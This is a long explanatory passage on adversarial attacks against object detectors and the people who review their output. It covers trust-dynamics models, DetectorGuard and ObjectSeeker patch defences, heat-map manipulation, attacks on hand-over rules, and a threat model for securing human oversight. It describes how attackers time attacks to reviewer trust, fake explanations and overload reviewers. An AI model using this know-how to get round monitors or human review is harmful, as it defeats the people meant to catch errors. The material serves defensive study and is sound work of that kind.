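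The full formula adds four other influences on reliance. Reliance falls linearly with self-confidence and rises linearly with time pressure. It also rises with the square of task complexity and falls with risk, steeply at first and then more gently. These terms don't always match the research that Fan and colleagues cite. They note that reliance may fall again when a task becomes overwhelming, but the squared term keeps rising. They also cite earlier findings that people are more willing to use AI when mistakes have serious consequences, whereas the formula makes them less willing. Neither mismatch affects the timing analysis, which sets all four influences to zero.

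In the paper's main example, an attack makes a self-driving car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A driver who relies little on the AI looks at the sign, notices the mistake and brakes. One who relies on it heavily may not look, but could still feel the car speed up when it should be slowing down, and take over. The full model includes this second chance as a fallback that applies when a trusted AI's output seems wrong. The timing analysis removes it by assuming that the fallback gives the same wrong answer as the attacked AI.

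### More attacks, but not more harm

In the main simulation, the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 90%. Reliance starts at 0.8, the threshold is 0.7 and α is 0.8. The attacker can attack any number of the ten tasks, and the measure of harm is the average error in the final decisions.

Harm peaked at a small number of attacks, then levelled off or declined. Fan and colleagues explain that repeated errors make the person stop relying on the AI, so further attacks on it have no effect. Attacks also did more harm when spread out than when they came one after another.

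The first result depends heavily on the assumption that the person is right 90% of the time and the AI only 80%. With no attack, someone who always trusts the AI gets 20% of decisions wrong on average. If one attack succeeds and the person then ignores the AI for the other nine tasks, the expected error is (1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10, or 19%, which is slightly better than with no attack. If the two accuracies are swapped, the same attack raises the error from 10% to 28%. The swapped case may be closer to some real checkpoints, because in the re-examination of security images described earlier, human inspectors wrongly cleared more than twice as many images as the model did. An attack that made those inspectors stop trusting their software could cause errors long after it ended.

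Fan and colleagues also varied the simulation's settings. Attacks did much more harm when the person was less accurate or when the threshold was lower, so the person kept accepting answers from an AI with a poor record. A more accurate AI reduced the harm too, but they conclude that human accuracy mattered more.

In this model, a person's accuracy affects the result only when their reliance on the detector is below the threshold, so an expert does no better than a beginner when neither checks. Training reviewers to recognise weapons or tumours will therefore help little unless they also look for themselves.

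### Does trust come back?

Fan and colleagues attribute the advantage of spreading attacks out to regained trust. Correct answers between attacks restore the person's reliance, they argue, so a later attack can succeed. For this comparison they fixed the score at 0.3 after an attacked task and 0.7 after any other. These numbers are simple enough to check by hand. Starting from 0.8, one attack gives

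0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

In the model, a reliance of 0.7 is exactly at the threshold and still counts as trust, so the person accepts the next answer. If that answer is correct, reliance becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.70, and it stays there however many correct answers follow. A later attack can succeed, but only because the person never stopped trusting the AI.

Once reliance drops below 0.7, it can't get back to that level, because each correct answer closes only a fifth of the remaining gap. From 0.65, for example, correct answers take it to 0.66, then 0.668, then 0.6744. The result is also very sensitive to the starting value. If reliance starts at 0.79 instead of 0.8, the first attack takes it to 0.692, and the person never trusts the AI again.

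The main simulation uses a different scoring rule, which is harder to reconcile with the results. A trusted AI gets a random score between 0.7 and 1, and a distrusted one gets a score between 0 and 0.3. As written, this rule means a person who starts at 0.8 can never lose trust, because a weighted average of numbers that are all at least 0.7 is also at least 0.7. Likewise, a person who had lost trust could never regain it. The simulated people did lose trust, so the program presumably also lowered the score after an attack, but that step is missing from the published description.

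It is still plausible that people would regain trust. If correct answers scored 0.85, the middle of the range for a trusted AI, a reliance of 0.65 would rise to 0.69 and then to about 0.72, back above the threshold. In the model, trust returns only if people score a correct answer above their own threshold, and a simulation can't show whether they do. The paper's mathematical argument can't show this either, because it assumes a low α, so that a single failure breaks trust at once, while the simulation uses a high one.

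### How people react to an AI's mistakes

Two studies give some support to the general form of the equation. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe a 1992 experiment in which Lee and Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust after each trial. Trust grew mildly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults. Lee and Moray's model of these ratings also started from the previous level of trust and adjusted it for recent performance. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* likewise found that, in a deepfake-detection task, people's willingness to agree with an AI depended on a level of trust that changed as they worked.

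A high starting value for trust is also reasonable. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, students searched slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with an automated aid, a task much like reviewing a detector's output. They initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable.

The equation is less realistic in giving good and bad scores the same weight. A person whose trust is 0.5 moves up by 0.04 after a score of 0.7 and down by 0.04 after a score of 0.3. Yang and colleagues found that failures changed people's trust more than successes did. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then gave them 40 pairs and asked which picture in each pair they had seen before. Participants chose, saw a recommendation from an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid.

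Trust also fell further when the final answer was wrong than when the person had avoided the aid's mistake. If reviewers react the same way, a false alarm they dismiss will reduce their trust in the detector less than one that leads them to evacuate a building.

Only a few experiments have had people work with a model under a real adversarial attack. In one, Lu, Li and colleagues asked people to identify birds with help from an image classifier that was normally 96% accurate (*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, 2023). The researchers attacked the classifier on five of the first 16 images, choosing the five at random for some participants and choosing images that people tend to be sure about for others. Everyone then saw the same ten images with no attack, and the classifier got all ten right.

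The 225 people in the analysis agreed with the classifier less often on those last ten images if its earlier errors had been on birds they were sure about. This effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation between participants, and the difference in their stated trust was not quite statistically significant. Whether the wrong answers were random or wildly implausible made no clear difference. Every group experienced attacks, so the experiment can't show how much the attacks reduced reliance overall. But it suggests that people judge a model mainly by the cases they can check themselves, so an attack that makes a detector miss something obvious to the reviewer is also likely to make the reviewer more wary of it.

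It is less clear whether an error damages trust more early or late. The equation gives recent results more weight, but the evidence is mixed. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, cite one robot study in which late failures hurt trust most and another in which severe early ones did. In their own experiment, 364 people played military operators or social media moderators and saw a classifier label 14 images, with at most one false alarm. Both the timing and the severity of the error affected trust. People rated their trust only once, at the end, so the ratings don't show whether they would have accepted the next alarm. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports that the timing of errors no longer has a significant effect when users have more control over how they use an algorithm's predictions. That might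 apply more to a radiologist than to a guard who can only accept or dismiss an alarm.

The evidence that fits the model least well comes from the same three researchers. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 people saw 40 text questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. People rated their trust on a seven-point scale, and a correct answer raised the rating by 0.37 points. Whether the previous answer had been correct made a difference of only 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Trust fell by about 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over the whole session. In the 2025 simulation, by contrast, four-fifths of a person's reliance carries over from each task to the next.

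The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Participants rated each answer, and someone can doubt one answer without changing their opinion of the system as a whole. The procedure as described also doesn't include telling participants which answers were right, so someone fooled on one question had no reason to be warier on the next.

Fan and colleagues counted an attack as "detected" when the participant rated their trust at 3 or less. The 2026 paper reports that trust fell as low as 2 after ten detected attacks in a row and rose above 5.8 after ten tasks without one. This is weak evidence that experience lowered trust, because a sceptical participant who gives low ratings to everything will produce long runs of "detections" followed by another low rating, even if their trust never changes.

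Evidence on recovery is also thin. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's average trust in a robot fell from 74.2 to 54.1 after it failed at a task, and an apology raised it to only 61.8. A run of correct answers from a baggage scanner may affect trust differently from an apology. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) found that teams playing a trivia game came to distrust a harmful AI assistant only after it had done significant damage.

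### When the reviewer never learns of the mistake

The equation requires a score after every task, but a successful hiding attack often doesn't produce one. A guard under alarm review who never sees the intruder has no reason to lower the detector's score, so reliance stays high until someone discovers the break-in. In the simulation, too many attacks destroy the trust they depend on, but this effect may be much weaker for hidden objects than for false alarms. Distrust wouldn't help this guard much either, because reviewers can judge every case themselves only under full review.

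Fan and colleagues also assume that an attack never deceives the person's perception. They cite two of the experiments described in the previous section, by Elsayed and colleagues and by Veerabadran and colleagues, but both found that altered images influence people. The effects were small, so the assumption is a fair approximation for most faint patterns. It fails for edited medical scans, because a radiologist who distrusted the software would still be relying on a false picture. Fan and colleagues list the fixed update rule and the linear modelling among the paper's weaknesses.

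### Checks that don't depend on trust

If reviewers check less when they trust the detector, an attacker who can predict their trust can also predict when nobody will check. Fan and colleagues suggest making the checks unpredictable. For example, a car could compare its camera detections with its map at random times, so an attacker can't tell when it will accept a manipulated sign without checking. A designer would still have to decide what the car does when the detections and the map don't match, since roadworks can add a real stop sign that isn't on the map.

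Human reviewers can also use random checks, which are a poor defence against someone who needs to succeed only once but a better one against a long campaign. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer judges a random 10% of cases without the detector's help and has a 70% chance of noticing an attack in any of them. A single attack gets past this check 93% of the time. But the chance that ten attacks all get past it is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, and one discovery may be enough to start an investigation.

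The simulation's threshold results also support a minimum rate of independent verification that stays in force however well the detector has been doing. Reviewers would have to record their judgement before seeing the detector's answer, as with the radiologists' first readings, and a second person would settle any disagreement. Under alarm review, the verified sample must include images that the detector did not flag, or it will never contain a hidden object.

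Another approach is to slow reviewers down when they seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Showing people arguments against the AI's answer when their trust was high, and arguments for it when their trust was low, reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance, although a pause gives people time to think without giving them new evidence. The tests did not include an attacker.

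### Watching how often reviewers agree

Managers can infer trust from people's decisions. Lu and colleagues used two measures that would suit a control room. The reliance fraction is the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. The switch fraction requires a record of the person's initial opinion, which a minimum rate of independent verification would supply.

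A high reliance fraction may mean that the detector is excellent or that nobody is checking it. With the simulation's settings, a person who is right 90% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of yes-or-no questions if they answered independently. A reviewer who agrees with that AI 98% of the time is probably not deciding independently. At a checkpoint where almost every bag is harmless, two careful judges would nearly always agree, so managers should measure agreement separately for flagged and unflagged bags.

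If the true agreement rate is 74%, the rate measured over 100 cases can easily be nine points too high or too low by chance. A sudden fall across a whole team is more informative, and could mean that the detector has started making errors that people can see, whether because of an attack or a dirty lens. A successful hiding attack may leave the agreement rate unchanged, since the detector and the reviewer both report nothing.

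Lu and colleagues suggest catching attacks meant to destroy trust by planting decoys among the cases that people find easy, where an attacker would expect errors to do the most damage. The defender already knows the right answer for each decoy, so if the detector suddenly gets one wrong, something has interfered with it. Decoys would not catch a smuggler who alters only the image of their own bag, because the decoys would be unaffected.

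The agreement records need protection because they show which reviewers accept nearly everything and at what times of day. An attacker would need this information to avoid the careful reviewers. Fan and colleagues recommend privacy measures that make such behaviour hard to infer or leak. A control room could start by keeping each reviewer's figures off the network that carries the camera feeds.

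## Warnings, heat maps and hand-over rules for the reviewer

Random checks and decoys work even when nobody suspects an attack. Other proposals give reviewers more information, such as a warning that someone may have attacked the image, or a heat map of what influenced the detector. Hand-over rules are meant to send reviewers the cases that the detector is likely to get wrong. But software calculates all three from the same image that the attacker may have altered, so an attacker can target them as well as the detector.

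### How DetectorGuard raises a warning

An attack warning could prompt a reviewer under alarm review to look at an image that the detector has not flagged. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first general method that provably protects object detectors against hiding attacks with patches. The method runs two models on each image and compares their results. One is an ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, which is accurate but easy to fool. The other is less accurate but harder to fool, and marks only where there seems to be an object, without identifying what kind.

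The second model is hard to fool because each piece of its evidence comes from a square of only 33 by 33 pixels. Neighbouring squares start 8 pixels apart, so an image 416 pixels wide gives a grid of 48 by 48 pieces. A patch p pixels wide can affect at most (p + 33 − 1) / 8 pieces in each direction, rounded up. A 32-pixel patch can therefore affect at most 8 by 8, or 64, of the 2,304 pieces, which is under 3%. In many ordinary networks, each piece of evidence can depend on the whole image, so a small patch can disturb nearly all of them.

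DetectorGuard then works as follows:

1. The second model scores each piece of evidence for every type of object and replaces negative scores with zero. A patch can wipe out the evidence it touches, but can't create negative evidence that cancels out the rest.
2. A window slides across the grid. At each position, the model combines the evidence inside the window and adds the result to every point there.
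3. The model marks each point whose highest score for any object passes a threshold, and discards the label.
4. DetectorGuard compares the marked points with the ordinary detector's boxes. If a box contains marked points, the box explains them and DetectorGuard clears them.
5. If the remaining points form a dense cluster, DetectorGuard raises an alert. It ignores scattered points, which are more likely to be errors.

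If the intruder at the fence wears a patch that hides people from the ordinary detector, the intruder's head and legs may still produce marked points, and since no box covers those points, the guard gets an alert.

When the ordinary detector reports a box in which the second model has marked no points, DetectorGuard accepts the box, because the second model often misses real objects. This keeps accuracy high on normal images but gives no protection against fabrication attacks. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking each box with a separate robust classifier, although their proof doesn't cover that addition.

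### What the guarantee covers

To test whether an object is safe, Xiang and Mittal take an unaltered image and zero out all the evidence that a patch in a given position could touch. They check whether enough marked points remain on the object to form a cluster, and repeat this for every patch position. If a cluster always remains, no single patch of that size can hide the object without triggering an alert, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

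Most objects fail this test, though an object that fails may still be hard to hide in practice. With YOLOv4 and everyday photographs from the VOC collection, the guarantee covered 24.6% of objects when the patch was far away, 18.6% when it was close and 7.5% when it was on the object. On COCO, a harder collection, it covered between 1.9% and 10.1%. A distant patch barely affects the evidence around the object, so even the 24.6% figure is low mainly because the second model misses many objects without any attack. Coverage was higher for large objects, including about 60% of dogs when the patch was close, but an intruder at the far end of a fence would look small in the image.

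The test also requires knowing where the object is, so a guard can't use it to check whether the defence holds for the frame on the screen. It can only estimate how often the defence holds. A detection counts even if the box covers only part of the object or has the wrong label. So a patch that makes the detector label a knife as an umbrella can still get a bag through, because the umbrella box accounts for the marked points and DetectorGuard raises no alert.

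False alerts are the main drawback for reviewers. With YOLOv4, DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 4.0% of clean VOC images, 1.6% of COCO images and 1.7% of images from the KITTI driving dataset. Xiang and Mittal call the loss from their defence negligible because average precision fell by less than one percentage point, but average precision doesn't measure a reviewer's time. If one of 10,000 VOC images were attacked, the reviewer would get about 400 false alerts and at most one true one.

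False alerts are a bigger problem in video. At ten frames per second, a false-alert rate of 1.7% means about 600 false alerts an hour. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a self-driving car could return control to the driver after an alert. Many of the false alerts would come in consecutive frames, but few drivers would put up with even five separate ones an hour. Xiang and Mittal expect that combining information from several frames could help.

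The false alert rate also depends on the ordinary detector's alarm threshold. Raising that threshold leaves fewer boxes, so more of the marked points have no box to explain them. An operator who raises it to reduce ordinary false alarms may therefore get more false attack warnings.

### Removing the patch instead of warning about it

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) tries to recover the hidden object instead of issuing a warning. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps sides, which makes 120 partly masked images. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masks covers the patch completely, and the detector can find whatever part of the object is still visible. The method then merges duplicate boxes and adds any new ones to the detector's normal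 output.

The table compares the two methods on the same detector, YOLOR, against a square patch that fills 1% of the image. It shows the share of objects each method provably protects, ignoring whether the label is right.

| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 61.9% | 13.7% | 44.6% |
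| Close to it | 25.1% | 49.8% | 8.0% | 31.8% |
| On it | 12.0% | 21.5% | 3.0% | 18.1% |

ObjectSeeker can also guarantee the right label, but for slightly fewer objects (58.9% instead of 61.9% for a distant patch on VOC). That would address the case of the knife labelled as an umbrella. ObjectSeeker needs a lot of computing time because the detector has to run on all 120 masked images. Xiang and colleagues estimate that with eight graphics processors and some further optimisation it could process 25 frames per second. DetectorGuard takes only about twice as long as an ordinary detector.

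For alarm review, these percentages translate into a limit on the attacker's chances. Suppose a patch beats the undefended detector with probability 0.8, the defence protects a share g of objects, and the reviewer wrongly dismisses 30% of the resulting alerts or alarms. If protected objects are otherwise as easy to hide as the rest, the attack succeeds with probability at most

0.8 × ((1 − g) + 0.3g)

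With a distant patch on VOC, this gives about 62% for DetectorGuard and 45% for ObjectSeeker. But the reviewer might dismiss DetectorGuard's alerts more often, since ObjectSeeker's ordinary box around a person is easier to check than DetectorGuard's message that something in the image is unexplained.

ObjectSeeker raises no attack alerts, so it has no false ones, but nobody learns that an attack has happened. A control room could log objects that the detector found only in the masked images. Many entries would be harmless errors, but several entries in a row from the same camera would be worth investigating.

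Newer defences without a proof often perform better in tests. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, including DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. In one test with a single patch, YOLOv3's average precision for people was 32% with no defence, 69% with either of those two, and 87% with the best newer methods, NutNet and NAPGuard. But attackers who know how a defence works can get around many of the newer ones. One method, PAD, resisted such attackers well but took about 30 seconds per image, and in physical tests it tended to misclassify people as patches and erase them.

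Zheng and colleagues also found that NAPGuard, which located patches most accurately, was not the best at restoring detections. They recommend judging defences by the restored detections. That makes sense for a machine acting alone, but a reviewer may benefit more from knowing exactly where the suspicious pattern is.

Researchers have continued to work on provable warnings for models that give a whole image one label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended such guarantees to images that the model gets wrong even without a patch, which earlier methods couldn't cover. A guarantee about labels doesn't transfer directly to boxes, because a detector has to find an unknown number of objects.

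### Attacks that trigger the warning

DetectorGuard's proof covers attackers who want to avoid an alert. Causing one is much easier, because the second model replaces negative scores with zero but sets no upper limit on positive ones. A printed pattern could in principle create strong evidence of an object where the ordinary detector finds nothing, though Xiang and Mittal did not test this. In their design an alert replaces all the detector's boxes for that image, so the attacker would also remove every detection. A system for reviewers should keep the boxes and highlight the unexplained area as well.

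*RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on text moderation. The attacker alters a hateful post so that the attack detector flags it, while the main classifier still correctly labels it as hate speech. Moderators check the flag, find nothing wrong with the classifier's answer and gradually lose trust in the attack detector. The company may then stop using the detector, leaving it unable to flag a real attack.

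Attackers could also overwhelm a screener with image warnings, even if their bags contain nothing illegal. If each warning takes 30 seconds to resolve, a group that triggers 100 warnings an hour uses up 50 minutes of the screener's time, and alarm fatigue may make the remaining checks worse. However, a printed patch leaves evidence. If the warning shows where the patch is, staff can remove it and question the passenger, which they can't do when the attacker has altered pixels on the link from the scanner.

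### A card-sorting tool for analysts

A warning alerts the reviewer to a possible problem, and a heat map might show what the problem is. In *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) propose using heat maps to help image analysts identify attacks. The US Air Force Research Laboratory funded the work, but the paper includes a disclaimer that its opinions are not the government's.

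The team built a prototype that puts each image on a card with information about it, and the analyst sorts the cards into "poisoned" and "benign". Each card can show a heat map made with Grad-CAM, a common method for image classifiers. If the model labels a picture of a dog as a parachute and the map highlights an empty corner, the analyst has reason to be suspicious. The analyst's choices are used to train a second model to recognise attacked images.

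The paper reports no results but lists questions the tool could help answer, including how analysts compare with automatic attack detectors and which explanations people find useful and convincing. The convincing explanations may not be the useful ones, since a manipulated map could convince an analyst without being useful.

Learning from analysts is also risky, because if an attack fools the analyst, the wrong label trains the second model to accept similar images. McCoppin and colleagues recognise this problem and ask how a model can choose images for labelling without learning from an attacker's data.

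The paper also suggests comparing the heat map with a prediction of where a person would look. A large difference might indicate a manipulated image, but it could also mean that the model is faulty or that the object doesn't stand out. The paper acknowledges that adversarial examples can also fool the neural networks that make these predictions.

A more basic limitation of heat maps for object detection is that they normally explain something the detector has reported, so a missed object usually has no map. The tool might help analysts reject a fabricated gun, but under alarm review it would not help them find a hidden one.

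### Changing the map but not the answer

A heat map is only useful against an attacker who can't control it. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) that tiny changes to an image can make its heat map look like almost anything while the model's answer stays the same. In one example, the altered image's map spelled out a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

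The attacker starts with an image x, the model's output g(x), its heat map h(x) and a target map hᵗ. The attacker then looks for an altered image x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The first term measures how far the new map is from the target, and the second measures how much the model's output has changed. The number γ sets the balance between them. After a few thousand small adjustments, a picture of a dog can have the heat map of a picture of a cat, while the model still classifies the picture as a dog and people can hardly see the change.

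Dombrowski and colleagues altered images to make their heat maps match chosen targets, using 100 images for each of six ways of making heat maps. The new maps closely resembled their targets, and the model's label never changed. Three other networks gave similar results. All four networks were image classifiers, and the attacker needed full access to the network.

Many heat maps show how the model's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, which is the slope of the output at that image. Two nearly identical images can give the same output but have very different slopes, and therefore different maps. Similarly, when someone walks around a rocky hillside at a constant height, the direction of the steepest slope can change sharply with every step.

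The team's defence is to calculate the heat map from a smoothed version of the network, in which gradual curves replace the sharp corners, while the original network still makes the prediction. This reduces the largest possible change in the map by an amount they can bound mathematically. In their tests, smoothing restored the original map, and attacks on the smoothed version were much less effective. Smoothing also needs only one pass through the network, while an older method that averages over noisy copies of the image needs 10 to 50.

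An attacker who wants to mislead a reviewer would have to control both the detector's answer and the heat map. McCoppin and colleagues give an example in which the heat map for one attacked image reveals the attacker's chosen class, while a manipulated map for another conceals it. A single example doesn't show how often this combination works, but it does show that an image can have a normal-looking heat map and still have been attacked.

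A model's supplier can also manipulate its explanations without touching any images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues mathematically that a model can be retrained to produce almost any heat map. Because realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, a developer can keep the model's answers the same on those images while changing how it responds to slight departures from them. Many heat maps depend on those responses. Smoothing may not help much if the supplier can retrain the model with it in mind.

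### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Even a genuine explanation is only worth showing if it helps people reject wrong answers. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested this in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, with 354 people who judged everyday photographs and 355 who judged photographs of birds. Each person saw 30 photographs with an AI's label and confidence score, and decided whether each label was right. Each group also saw one of five types of explanation, or none.

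The explanations used examples rather than heat maps, showing up to five training images that the AI rated as similar to the photograph. The most detailed versions also marked which parts matched, such as a hen's head and neck. People rejected the AI's wrong answers more accurately with these marked examples than with any of the alternatives.

The participants were in a good position to notice errors. Half of the AI's answers in the pool of photographs were wrong, everyone had to get a perfect score on a practice test, and the researchers removed six people whose results were close to chance. A reviewer whose detector is nearly always right has less reason to study the explanation. The participants were also amateurs, and professionals may gain less from examples of objects they already know well.

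The user study included no photographs from an attack. The researchers tested the models separately, without human reviewers, on images with an adversarial patch designed to make a classifier label them as a toaster. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 55.0%, and the best of the new models reached 59.9%. The new models were only slightly harder to fool, so a reviewer would still see many wrong answers during an attack. It is not known whether the matched examples would help the reviewer spot those answers or make them more convincing.

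The study did not compare its examples with heat maps either, though Nguyen and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which examples improved people's accuracy more than heat maps did. Examples would probably suit a gun detector, because a reviewer who sees training images of pistols beside an enlarged picture of a boy's hand can compare the shapes directly, whereas a heat map would only highlight the hand. Researchers would have to test whether this helps during an attack by giving some reviewers genuine explanations, some manipulated ones and some none, then counting how many in each group accept the false box.

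### Deciding which cases go to a person

The same researchers also tested splitting the images between the AI and people, with the AI handling those for which its confidence was high and people judging the rest. This was more accurate than leaving every image to either the AI or the people.

"Learning to defer" is a more general version of this idea, in which a hand-over rule learns from data who should decide each case. The machine's cost is its expected error. A person's cost is that person's expected error plus a charge for consulting them, which represents time or money. The rule picks whoever has the lower cost. With one reviewer, it hands over a case when

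machine's error > reviewer's error + cost of consulting

In this invented example, a checkpoint gets 1,000 images an hour. The machine is wrong on 2% of the 900 easy images and 24% of the 100 difficult ones, and the reviewer is wrong on 5% of both. If each consultation counts as 5% of an error, the threshold for handing over an image is a 10% machine error rate, so only the difficult images go to the reviewer. The hand-over rule reduces the expected number of errors from 18 + 24 = 42 an hour to 18 + 5 = 23.

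The reviewer needs 30 seconds per image and can check 120 an hour, enough for all 100 difficult images. An attacker then alters 200 easy images so that the hand-over rule classes them as difficult, although the detector would still be as accurate on them as before. The queue grows to 300, and the detector's answer stands for any image the reviewer doesn't reach.

If the reviewer takes images from the queue at random, 40 of the 100 difficult ones get a human check. The expected number of errors rises to about 37, which removes most of the benefit of having a reviewer. If the system puts the most doubtful images first, and the attacker has made the altered ones look the most doubtful, the reviewer spends the whole hour on easy images. The expected number of errors is then about 46, worse than the machine alone, because the reviewer is less accurate than the machine on easy images. Putting doubtful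 images first is sensible in normal conditions, but a control room should choose at least some of the reviewer's images at random.

An attacker who wants to get one image through would instead make a difficult image look easy. The machine's decision then stands, and the review queue stays the same length. For any case that the rule leaves to the machine, the attacker is in the same position as under alarm review.

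### Training the rule to resist attacks

In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on the hand-over rule itself. "Two-stage" means that developers train the machine and any artificial experts first, then the rule. An attacker can push a case away from the best decision-maker or towards a particular one. In the paper's example, a specialist paid per case has an accomplice steer extra cases their way. A smuggler might want to steer a bag to the least careful screener.

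Their defence, SARD, penalises the rule during training if a small change to the image can alter how it weighs the machine against the experts. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and on object detection with VOC. The targeted attack sends CIFAR-100 cases to an expert with little relevant knowledge and VOC cases to an expert on animals.

| Test and measure | Rule | No attack | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
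|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | Ordinary | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| VOC, mean average precision | Ordinary | 44.4% | 9.7% | 17.4% |
| VOC, mean average precision | SARD | 43.9% | 39.0% | 39.7% |

Under the ordinary rule, the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.8% to 13.4% by causing the wrong expert to decide, without changing anyone's answer. SARD prevented most of this damage. When there was no attack, SARD lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points on CIFAR-100 and very little on VOC. It also worked in a test on predicting house prices.

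SARD's mathematical guarantee is much weaker than DetectorGuard's. It guarantees "consistency", meaning that as training brings SARD's substitute loss close to its minimum, the hand-over rule's loss under attack also approaches the lowest achievable value, provided that the main model is close to its own best. That value may still be high, and the guarantee doesn't ensure that a particular image will reach the right person. It also covers only small changes spread across the image, not a conspicuous printed patch.

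The experiments used software in place of human experts. On CIFAR-100, the experts were simulations that answered correctly 94% of the time in their assigned categories. On VOC, they were two detectors, one trained on animals and the other on vehicles. Unlike people, these experts don't get tired. Montreuil and colleagues warn that attackers could overload experts, but their cost formula doesn't raise the penalty as an expert's caseload grows or limit how many cases an expert can take. A rule for human reviewers would need a penalty that rises as the queue grows and an alarm for when the queue grows unusually fast.

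The analysis also assumes that the altered image affects only the rule, while the machine and the experts answer as if they had seen the original. At a real checkpoint, the detector would normally receive the altered image too. An attacker could then try to use a single change to the image to make the detector miss the knife and make the rule treat the bag as an easy case.

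## Securing the review stage: the German BSI threat model and the EU AI Act

Warnings, heat maps and hand-over rules only help if the reviewer receives them unaltered and can act on them. Instead of attacking the detector, an attacker could steal the reviewer's password, cut the connection to the screen or bribe the person watching it. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue that human review gives attackers a new target, which organisations should protect like any other part of the system. The team is from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and two research institutions.

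### Four conditions for effective oversight

Ditz and colleagues take their definition of effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues, who list four conditions. Epistemic access means reviewers know enough about the system and about what will happen if they step in. Causal power means they can change the outcome. Self-control means they can control their own actions, which exhaustion, alcohol or a threat can prevent. Fitting intentions means they want to do the job properly. A criminal who takes the job to sabotage it fails this last condition, and so does someone who has stopped caring because of bad working conditions.

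In the earlier formulas, the reviewer's chance c of catching a hidden object depends on knowledge, self-control and intentions. It does not depend on causal power, because a guard may spot the intruder and still be unable to get anyone sent to the fence.

### How the threat model works

Threat modelling is a standard way to look for weaknesses in a computer system before an attacker finds them. An analyst first draws a diagram of where data goes, marks the points where it passes between parties with different rights (trust boundaries), and lists what needs protecting (assets). The analyst then works through the possible threats, chooses countermeasures and checks for gaps.

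In Ditz and colleagues' diagram, users send inputs to an AI system and get outputs back. The AI system sends operating data to the reviewers, who can intervene in it. The reviewers use their own decision-support software, report to management, and receive guidelines from an outside advisory board. Trust boundaries normally separate parties with different rights to read data or run programs. Ditz and colleagues add the right to intervene to these rights, so the reviewers must rank above the AI system, which must not be able to overrule them.

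Ditz and colleagues count the four conditions among the assets to protect, along with the usual three aims of computer security, which are to keep information secret, keep it correct and keep the system running. For threats they use STRIDE, a checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Matching each threat to an asset shows what the reviewer would lose in an attack. Shutting down the reviewers' software takes away knowledge, cutting their network connection takes away the power to intervene, and bribing them corrupts their intentions. Ditz and colleagues classify a stolen login as a loss of self-control, because the system records whatever the thief does as the reviewer's action.

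They propose six countermeasures:

- intrusion detection on the computers and networks involved
- encryption of stored data and data in transit
- network management that filters out floods of traffic
- transparency about the system's components and training data
- training that prepares reviewers for phishing, threats and bribes, with a safe way to report them
- red teaming, in which an independent group attacks the system to find its flaws

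Ditz and colleagues call this a minimum. They modelled an abstract system and did not test anyone. They also did not estimate how likely or damaging each threat is, though they recommend doing so for a real system.

Most of the list would suit any office network. The training covers people who manipulate reviewers but not images that mislead them, and nothing on the list gives the reviewer a second view of the scene. Ditz and colleagues suggest that transparency could help against adversarial examples. It could help a buyer find out that a detector's training data came from a dubious source, but an intruder wearing a jumper with an adversarial pattern doesn't need to tamper with that data.

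### Applying the method to the fence camera

The following example, which does not come from Ditz and colleagues, applies their method to the camera at the fence, with a detector, a guard at a screen and a patrol that responds to the guard's decisions.

| Place | What to protect | Trust boundary | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera link | Genuine frames, in order and on time | Between the outdoor equipment and the control-room network | Authenticated, numbered frames; a locked cabinet; an alarm when a check fails or frames stop |
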